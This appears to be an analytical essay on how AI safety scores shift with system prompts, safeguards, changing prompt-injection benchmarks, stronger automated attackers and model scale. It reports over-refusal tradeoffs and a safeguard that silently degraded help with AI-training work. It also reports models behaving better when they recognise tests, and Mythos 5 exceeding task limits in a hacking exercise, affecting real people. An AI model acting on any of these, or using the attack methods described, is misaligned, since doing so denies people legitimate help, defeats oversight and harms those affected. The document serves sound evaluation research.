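In the self-harm conversations, results differed more between the API and claude.ai than between any two of the four newest models on the API. On single requests about self-harm, the models already gave a safe response about 99% of the time without a system prompt, which left little room for improvement.

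For elections, the system prompt made no measurable difference. One model's score rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but on the same test, run through the API with no system prompt, one scored 88% and the other 93%, so a gap of five points can arise by chance. On single election requests, almost every score was already 100%.

The exception is Sonnet 4.6's score on child safety, which fell from 95% on the API to 84% on claude.ai. The margins of error are three and six points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. A system prompt includes instructions on many things besides safety, such as answer length, and one of these may have made the model less cautious.

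### How much of the difference is due to the prompt?

Claude.ai may differ from the API in more than its system prompt. Anthropic describes the API setup as having no system prompt "or other product-specific instructions", which leaves open what else the product adds. Thinking doesn't explain the difference for Fable 5.1, which always thinks in both places. For models that let users turn thinking off, Anthropic averages over both settings, so the comparison would be affected if the two products offered different settings. The simplest way to isolate the prompt's effect would be to send the prompt through the API with everything else unchanged. Outside researchers could do this too, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

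Another concern is that Anthropic revises the prompt in response to its own tests. Before releasing Opus 4.8, it found that the model had become more likely to suggest clinically disputed substitutes for self-harm and to make inaccurate promises about the confidentiality of crisis lines. Anthropic strengthened the prompt, and these problems became less common. It also revised the prompt for Fable 5.1, which tended to agree with users that self-harm can bring relief, and reported a partial improvement. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but if the same conversations are used to find a problem and check the fix, the prompt will appear to work better than it does on new conversations.

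The repair also applies only in the product. Developers who build on the API without a system prompt of their own get the model with its regressions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar objection about the model's use as an agent, where Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7. The paper questions whether safeguards really close such a gap, because they are a patch applied at deployment.

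A stricter prompt also makes models refuse more acceptable requests. With Fable 5.1, the claude.ai setup prevented 4.86 harmful responses per 100 harmful requests and added 0.34 refusals per 100 acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. It therefore prevents more harmful responses than it adds refusals as long as users send fewer than about 14 acceptable sensitive requests for each harmful one. The break-even point is about 3 for Sonnet 5 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Acceptable requests probably outnumber harmful ones by much more than this, so most of these prompts cause many refusals for each harmful response they prevent. That can still be worthwhile, because a bad answer about suicide does far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

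### Performance lost to safeguards

Classifiers can also lower a model's scores on work that has nothing to do with misuse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Anthropic reported scores for two generations of the same pair:

| Generation | Mythos (safeguards off) | Fable (safeguards on) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 42% |
| 5.1 | 61% | 56% |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5 points and Fable 5's by about 3. Given the standard errors, the true loss for Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points, so the apparent increase in the loss from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be noise. Fable 5.1 scored 16 points higher than Fable 5 without safeguards and 14 points higher with them, so users of the public product got slightly less improvement than the change in the weights would have allowed.

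Other benchmarks don't show exactly how much the safeguards lowered scores. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of office and business software, Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of 324 trials with its safeguards on. Mythos 5, an older model, completed 79.3% with them off. Safeguards interrupted 15 of Fable 5.1's trials, sending 11 to a fallback model and ending the other four, which counted as failures. If Fable 5.1 would have completed all 15 and the fallback model completed none, the safeguards lowered its score by 4.6 points, enough to explain the 1.5-point gap between the two models. If the fallback model did as well as Fable 5.1 would have done, they lowered it by at most 1.2 points, slightly less than the gap. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, and Anthropic says this probably lowered its result. Anthropic gave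 no score without safeguards, so the size of the loss is unknown.

False alarms add up in long tasks. When Anthropic had teams of agents rebuild whole programs, the classifiers sent under 1% of turns to a fallback model, but 72% of runs included at least one such turn. If a classifier flagged 0.5% of turns at random, it would interrupt about 71% of tasks that took 250 turns. The 0.38-point increase in refusals from the 2025 study would rarely affect someone asking a single question, but a classifier with the same error rate could interrupt most of the tasks of an agent that works for hours.

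At launch, a safeguard made Fable 5 silently give worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models. Understanding AI reports that a backlash led Anthropic to switch openly to Opus 4.8 for such requests. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on that subject before the change had no way to tell the safeguard's effect from a weakness in the model.

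## When has the test changed rather than the system?

A safety score can move while the model and its safeguards stay the same, because the testers have changed the test. Anthropic published results for Opus 5 in July 2026 and new results for the same model in the Fable 5.1 card less than six weeks later. Most of the scores had moved:

| Test of Opus 5, without injection probes | July | September |
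|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, original attacker, thinking on | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, thinking on | not reported | 90.93% |
| Computer use, labelled "without thinking" | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Browser use, thinking on | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Refusals of malicious requests to Claude Code | 89.0% | 83.6% |

Part of the change in the prompt injection scores comes from the fallbacks Anthropic switched on in September. The rest comes from changes to the attacks, scenarios and settings.

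The Claude Code row involves no fallback. Both cards describe 61 malicious requests, each run ten times with no added safeguards, and Anthropic explains the difference in Opus 5's scores only as "evaluation updates". Opus 5 failed to refuse about 33 more times out of 610 on the September version, which is more than chance would usually produce. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% on that version, almost seven points ahead of Opus 5. Comparing that result with Opus 5's July score would make the two models look about equal.

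### Retired and enlarged benchmarks

By July, Anthropic had stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming, an older benchmark of attacks on agents. It said Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished them. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's set of fixed prompt injections, which also covers computer use. Dropping a test that every new model passes makes sense, but the old and new scores can't be compared directly. Scores improve until the old test is no longer useful, then get worse on the new one, even if the models have improved steadily throughout.

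The replacement soon changed too, growing from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Several changes could explain why Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%:

- The nine new scenarios may be harder. If the old 28 still averaged 2.0% and all scenarios count equally, the new ones would have to average about 13.5%.
- The new attacks come from competitions in the second quarter of 2026 and may be stronger. Some of them may target the old scenarios.
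- The mix of tasks may have shifted. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, so a larger share of computer-use scenarios would raise the average.
- The September runs included blocking classifiers and fallbacks.

The rate for the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 weights rose from 2.6% in July to 6.5% in September, a factor of 2.5, and Opus 5's rate rose by a factor of 2.4. Such similar increases suggest a common cause, possibly harder attacks or scenarios. Fallback seems a less likely cause because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often after a fallback, although the requests that fell back differed in kind from those that didn't.

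In this case, the harder test could hide part of the improvement. On the September version, the rate fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, nearly a fivefold reduction. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's July rate would make the reduction look only twofold.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, even within one version of the test. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It did not test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on computer use, so Qwen's average leaves out the area where Fable 5.1 did worst.

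### Attacks built on older models

Most of these tests use attacks developed against earlier models, which tends to favour new ones. Suppose an attacker who practises on either of two models will succeed against that model 10% of the time, but only 40% of the attacks that beat one model also beat the other. If the attacker practises on the old model and then runs the same attacks on both, they will succeed 10% of the time against the old model and 4% against the new one. The new model will look two and a half times as robust, even though the two are equally easy to attack. This advantage disappears once attackers start practising on the new model, so every model in a series could look better at launch than its predecessor without any of them being harder to attack.

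Models that people attacked to build the benchmark are at a disadvantage, because they face attacks tailored to them. In July, Anthropic marked the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason.

Luck in selecting the attacks adds to the effect. If 1,000 attacks each have a 10% chance of working against either of two models, about 100 will work against the first, and the testers keep those. If they reuse the original results, the attacks' success rate is 100% against the first model and about 10% against the second. If they rerun the 100 attacks on both models, the rate is about 10% for each. Rerunning the attacks removes the effect of luck, but not of any tailoring. Gray Swan limited the tailoring by choosing attacks that worked against several of the target models.

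In September, Anthropic left out the targeted models, which makes the remaining ones easier to compare with each other. But the remaining models all face attacks designed for something else, so their absolute rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

Anthropic also changed its description of its browser test, calling the test "adaptive" in the July card but not in the September card. The September description is more accurate because the attacks adapted only to Opus 4.7.

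### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

In September, Gray Swan ran two versions of its Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. With thinking on, the shares of attempts that succeeded were:

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Original, with probes | Stronger, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
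| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |

Without probes, Sonnet 5 stayed first and Opus 5 fell from second place to last. With probes on, Fable 5.1 moved from third place to first. These are rankings of whole systems, because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests sent to every model except Sonnet 5.

The apparent effect of thinking also reversed with the stronger attacker. Against the original attacker, turning thinking off raised Opus 5's rate from 2.68% to 3.61% and lowered Sonnet 5's from 0.3% to 0.15%, though the Sonnet figures rest on very few successes. Against the stronger attacker, turning it off lowered Opus 5's rate to 84.94% and doubled Sonnet 5's to 40.30%. A company that used one of these tests to choose a model and thinking setting could easily make the wrong choice for the other attacker.

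It's hard to say which ranking is closer to the truth. The stronger attacker's longer and more varied training should make it less dependent on the quirks of older models. But Anthropic doesn't specify which models it trained against. If they included Opus 5 but not Fable 5.1, some of the gap between the two could come from attacks tailored to Opus 5. Both attackers also trained on the 40 scenarios in the test, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, not a realistic threat, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark from now on.

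Across the cards, Opus 5's coding rate therefore rises from 0.56% to 90.93%, a factor of about 160. Gray Swan ran both attackers in September, so we can split that increase into two parts. The original attacker's rate rose about fivefold between July and September, mostly because of fallback. Changing the attacker accounts for the remaining factor of 34. If testers replace an attacker without such an overlap, readers can't connect the old results to the new.

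### Thinking that nobody had turned off

Gray Swan mislabelled runs as "without thinking" in July because Anthropic's API had begun turning thinking on by default for its latest models, and Gray Swan hadn't turned it off.

The error affects the July "without thinking" results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in coding and computer use, along with every comparison that used them. The most important is between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, which really did have thinking off:

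| Thinking off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, mislabelled | Opus 5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17.44% | 0.41% | 3.61% |
| Computer use | 6.21% | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Computer use, with probes | 3.75% | 0.43% | 3.29% |

With thinking off, Opus 5 had seemed about 16 times as robust as Opus 4.8 in computer use. The corrected factor is 1.7, and with probes the improvement almost disappears. Fallback may have raised the corrected figures, especially in coding. It probably had little effect in computer use, since Opus 5 scored only 0.18% with thinking on and fallback available. The July comparisons with thinking on remain valid, including those for Mythos 5, which Gray Swan tested only in that mode.

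The browser results "without thinking" are less certain. Anthropic has not reported an error in them, but it notes in its September card that users can't turn thinking off in Claude Cowork, where it runs the browser test. The July rates with and without thinking were close for Opus 5 (3.70% and 4.30%) and for Sonnet 5 (0.93% and 1.01%), as they would be if both runs had used thinking. But the rates for Opus 4.8 differed widely, so the setting evidently affected that model. Perhaps thinking makes little difference to the newer models in a browser, or perhaps some of these runs were mislabeled too.

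### Nineteen fewer browser environments

Between July and September, the browser test shrank from 129 environments to 110. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 in July and 6.04% of the time against Fable 5, which has the same weights, in September. Fable 5.1's new weights can't have caused this fall, because neither product uses them.

Removing environments can't explain the whole drop either, if the 110 environments all came from the original 129. The July rate corresponds to about 383 successes in 1,290 attempts. With ten attempts per environment, dropping 19 environments could remove at most 190 successes. That would leave 193 successes in 1,100 attempts, or 17.5%, and at least 52 broken environments. Anthropic recorded about 66 successes and 18 broken environments. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, whose rates also fell, the removals could account for the whole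 change.

Fallback probably doesn't explain the rest. In July, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 slightly more often than against Mythos 5, so handing requests to Opus 4.8 should not have cut the rate by much. But Anthropic may have replaced some environments as well as removing others, revised the attacks, or changed the instructions and tools in Cowork. The September runs also used "high effort", a setting that lets the model work longer on a task, while the July card gives no effort level for this test. All of these could have changed at once, so it's impossible to tell from the two published rates which one made the difference.

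Comparing Mythos 5 in July with Fable 5.1 in September would suggest that attacks had become 11 times less successful. On the September test alone, the attack success rate fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1, a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of 4.9 does not come from the new weights, and its cause is unexplained. Anthropic could narrow down the cause without running new tests by publishing the July results for only the environments it kept in September.

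### Defences that did well on fixed tests

Anthropic warns in its cards that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers that adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust.

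Two of the defences change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, let through 96% or 98% of attacks, depending on the attacker. For these prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. In a two-by-two comparison that used only the fixed attacks, such a safeguard would have seemed to provide nearly all the protection.

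The study also broke defences that train the model on examples of attacks, so changes to the weights can look just as misleadingly strong as added safeguards. Readers can't use its attack success rates to rank the defences, because the study tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper where possible. The rates also cover each defence on its own, and a product with several layers of defence might do better.

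Public tests can become easier if their prompts end up in a safeguard's training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten public classifiers on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while one of IBM's classifiers fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that contaminated training data may explain the gaps. But the new prompts also differed in kind, often presenting harmful requests as business or research, so they may have been harder. Testing the classifiers on reworded public prompts of the same difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

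### When the model recognises a test

Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and tracks how easily people can oversee them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, found that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

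In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

How often a model mentions being in a test is a poor measure of how often it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI results for Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Opus 5 also said it suspected a test less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic could not explain why. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity still found cases where it was aware of a test but didn't say so.

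That kind of analysis gives a higher figure for newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

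A simple model shows why the effect matters. Let w be the share of test conversations that the model recognises as tests, a its rate of bad behaviour in those, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is

w × a + (1 − w) × u

Suppose that an old model and a new one both behave badly 2% of the time when they recognise a test and 10% of the time when they don't. If the old model recognises 30% of the tests, it behaves badly in 7.6% of them. If the new one recognises 80%, it behaves badly in 3.6%. The measured rate has fallen by about half, but in real use, where neither model suspects a test, both behave badly 10% of the time.

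A factorial design would not catch this, because the ability to recognise tests is in the weights. A tester who swapped the weights while holding the safeguards and the test fixed would credit the whole improvement to a safer model. Testers have to vary whether the model recognises the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Those experiments suggest that u can be higher than a, but the size of the gap may differ between models and tests.

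Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

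Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even when it reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises deserves less weight, because the model might have acted differently if it had believed the consequences were real.

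## Does robustness rise with capability when safeguards are held fixed?

New models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, so when attacks succeed less often against a new model with the safeguards off, the cause could be greater capability, better safety training, or both. If greater capability itself makes models more robust, each new model should be harder to attack even when its developer does no extra work on safety. Otherwise, the gains depend on that work and could stop or reverse.

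People who argue that capability helps safety may mean that larger models (those with more parameters) are more robust, or that models with higher scores on tests of ability are more robust, whatever their size. A more modest claim is that safety training works better on larger models, so size helps only developers who do the training. The evidence for this claim is better than for the other two.

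### Size without safety training

The cleanest evidence on size comes from families of open models, because developers train the many sizes in a family in much the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive, then ran automated attacks that alter the input without changing the right answer. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness.

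Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, one attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

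In one test that more closely resembled chatbot use, Howe and colleagues sent harmful requests to versions of Qwen2.5 tuned for conversation, and the larger models were consistently more robust. These versions had already been through safety training, which the researchers think explains the difference.

### Safety training on larger models

The classifiers also went through adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data and retrain it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power in total because each round takes more on a larger model. A developer would therefore do better with a large model if good attack examples are scarce, and with a small one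 if computing power is.

Larger models did not pull ahead during this training. When they started with an advantage they kept it, but it didn't grow.

Larger models coped better with attacks that differed somewhat from those in training. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text slightly within the prompt, the large models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. In one case, small models benefited more than larger ones. After training on a weak attack, the small models' failure rate against a much stronger one fell from above 95% to below 75%.

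Attackers can also spend more computing power, so the study compared the two budgets. Suppose that an attacker needs computing power A to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose developer has spent D on adversarial training, and that

A = c × D^s

where c and s are constants for a given model. If s is 1, doubling the defence budget forces the attacker to double too. Howe and colleagues found values below 1 at every size of Pythia they studied. With a value of 0.5, for example, a developer who doubled the budget would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. An attacker who also doubled would come out ahead.

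Larger models had a higher c, so attacking them took more compute for the same amount of compute spent on defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually have the advantage. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that developers keep making models larger and continue adversarial training as the models grow.

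### A theory in which bigger is safer

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, reach a more optimistic conclusion in a narrower setting. They study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their theory covers a much simplified language model with a single layer, which learns to predict numbers from N examples. An adversary can shift the kind of task the model faces by a distance ρ. The model's worst-case error is then at most

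normal error + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ²/√N + a small remainder

where d is the number of input variables, C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on ρ, m or N, and m measures the model's capacity. Technically, m is the width of its attention heads, the parts of the network that relate different pieces of the input to each other. Because m appears under a square root, a model with four times the capacity can tolerate about twice the shift before the second term reaches the same value. The result is an upper limit on the error, so it guarantees more for large models without showing that small ones actually do worse. In simulations that departed somewhat from the theory's assumptions, the tolerable shift still grew roughly as the square root of capacity, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5.

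The team then tested 21 real models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a classification task with a few labelled examples, deliberately mislabelled some of them, and recorded the largest share of mislabelled examples at which the model still answered at least 70% of questions correctly. With eight examples, that share was 44% for the 0.5-billion version of Qwen2.5, 51% for the 1.5-billion version and 59% for the 3-billion version. With four examples, it was 60% for the 3-billion version and 57% for the 7-billion version.

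These results provide little evidence about attacks. When more than half of the examples in a two-way choice have the wrong label, a model that learned the rule from them would give mostly wrong answers. A model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it learned before seeing the examples, which is a different kind of robustness from the one the theory describes. The measure also depends on ability, since a model that scores below 70% with perfectly labelled examples is assigned a tolerance of zero. This definition must account for some of the 0.90 correlation that Zhang and colleagues report between accuracy without mislabelling and tolerance across the 21 models. They describe the experiment as a qualitative stress test and leave real adversarial prompts to future work.

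### Protected by not understanding

Results from real jailbreaks are more complicated. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 open models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both directly and with 11 kinds of jailbreak, and the main tests used no external safeguards.

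Model size had almost no relation to average attack success, with a rank correlation of +0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, well within what chance would produce. The average combines two opposite patterns. Models with better scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were much less likely to answer plain harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71), but two of the more sophisticated attacks succeeded more often against them (+0.54 and +0.55).

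Wang and colleagues explain the second pattern by pointing out that some attacks work only if the model can follow a long conversation or a complicated set of instructions. Two models in the MobiLlama family gave harmful answers to 53% and 64% of plain harmful questions, but to only 1% and 9% when the attack took place over several turns, even though they did not refuse more often. In a separate check of relevance, the families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers. This protection disappears as models improve. In the SmolLM2 family, one attack never worked on the version with 135 million parameters, but it worked 34% of the time on the next size up and 61% of the time on the version with 1.7 billion.

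Wang and colleagues found the same division when they compared small models with larger relatives. A 12-billion-parameter version of StableLM answered 19% of plain harmful questions, while the 1.6-billion chat version answered 76%. Under one of the sophisticated attacks, the larger model failed 94% of the time and the smaller one 80%.

It is unclear how much of this applies to leading models. They can all follow a long conversation, so a lack of understanding does little to protect them, and further gains in ability may not make them more vulnerable in the same way. The 59 models also come from only 15 families, and models in a family share a developer and much of their training, so the correlations rest on less independent evidence than 59 unrelated models would provide.

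### Correlations among leading models

Researchers outside the companies can't vary the size of a leading model while holding its training fixed, so they can only compare existing models. The usual method comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren and colleagues combined models' results on a range of ability tests into one capability score and correlated it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. By this standard, a weak correlation counts in a benchmark's favor because it suggests that the benchmark measures something other than general capability. It also suggests that making models more capable won't by itself do much to improve the kind of safety the benchmark measures.

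Two public competitions run by Gray Swan have since produced correlations of this kind for attacks on agents. In the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 60,000 attempts worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results and compares attack success with scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. More capable models resisted attacks somewhat better overall, but so inconsistently that the paper calls the correlation limited.

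Its argument relies on particular pairs of models. GPT-4.5, for instance, was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and much more capable, but not proportionally more robust. Exceptions like this show that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but they can't rule out that more capable models are more robust on average. Another pair, o3-mini and o4-mini, is a doubtful comparison. The two had similar ability and very different robustness, but o4-mini was not in the competition, so it faced only attacks that people had developed on other models.

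*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

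Thirteen models are too few to establish that capability and robustness are unrelated, though people sometimes cite this result as evidence that they are. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. A true correlation of −0.55, which would be a substantial benefit from capability, fits the data as well as a correlation of zero. The organisers would need about 80 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31.

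Models of similar ability differed considerably in robustness, which is the better evidence against a strong effect of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini, compared with 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer and its training recipe matter more than raw capability.

Within families, more capable models did seem more robust. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, against the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0%, and against the small Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. These comparisons hold the developer fixed, but not always the settings. The organisers turned thinking off for Opus and Sonnet but could not do so for Haiku. The tests of Opus 4.8 showed that thinking can change the attack success rate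 a great deal, in either direction.

Comparing successive models from one developer does not show whether capability improves robustness either, because training methods change along with capability. Without safeguards, attack success on Claude models has risen between some releases and fallen between others. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold increase in jailbreak time comes from only two systems, both tested with safeguards.

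### GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

Models of different sizes that a company releases together make a better comparison, because they probably share more of their training. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. On a set of medical questions for professionals, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7.

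The models' ranking on prompt injection depends on the test. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For search and function-calling (the model's use of outside programs), the figures are one minus the score OpenAI reports.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| OpenAI's known attacks on search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
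| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect attacks | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

On Gray Swan's benchmark, the most capable model was the most robust by a wide margin. But it was the least robust on OpenAI's indirect test, where the attack arrives through a tool rather than from the user, according to figures from an August update to the card reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On a third test, Terra was the most robust. On a fourth, which covered attacks through connectors, all three models resisted at least 99.9% of attacks, so their scores are too close to rank them.

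The rates in the bottom row are close. OpenAI would need about 3,600 independent attempts against each model to tell 3.77% from 2.94% with confidence, and more if successes cluster in a few scenarios. The safest reading of that test is that Sol had no advantage over Luna.

At least two things could explain why capability had an effect on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, can send a prompt, see how the model responds and try again, while Gray Swan's attacks are fixed. A more capable model might recognise existing attacks better without being harder for a persistent attacker to break. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. If that training worked well on all three models, it may have removed most of the differences between them against GPT-Red while leaving differences against other attackers.

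The safeguards may not have been the same either. OpenAI added new classifiers to Sol and Terra that read the models' activations and can stop unsafe answers, with a focus on sensitive subjects such as hacking. Its card does not list these classifiers for Luna. Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, so the classifiers could have blocked some of its attacks on Sol and Terra but none on Luna. In that case, part of the gap in the top row would be due to the safeguards.

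Even model names have become ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updates released on 6 August, covers new versions of Sol and Luna, but users of the coding tool Codex kept the July versions. The names of OpenAI's older models are ambiguous too. VentureBeat had reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connector attacks, but its score in the GPT-5.6 card is 1.000. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of earlier models and can differ from those it published at launch.

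### Different training at the same size

If training matters more than size, changing a model's training without changing its size should make a large difference, and Wang and colleagues found several cases in which it did. Some developers publish a small model both after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and after a further stage of preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Preference training usually made the models easier to jailbreak. For MiniCPM-2B, the average attack success rate rose from 42% to 61%, and the rate of answering harmful questions asked directly rose from 19% to 46%. This is probably because the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusing.

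Safety data can have an even larger effect. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two other models of the same size were also trained to imitate models from the same family, but their training data included examples of reasoning about safety. Their average rates were 7% and 2%.

Adversarial training also worked well when Wang and colleagues applied it to three vulnerable models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, cutting average attack success from 58% to 10%. Attack success averaged 68% on the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM chat model and 51% on the 12-billion version, so training reduced it much more than a sevenfold increase in size did. The attack used in training stopped working completely, but two others still succeeded about 20% of the time, and the multi-turn attack succeeded about as often as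 before. Howe and colleagues found the same limit when they changed the position of the attack text.

How a model is trained to be safe can matter as much as whether it refuses at all. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that those trained with several kinds of safety data together were best at retaining their refusals after tampering.

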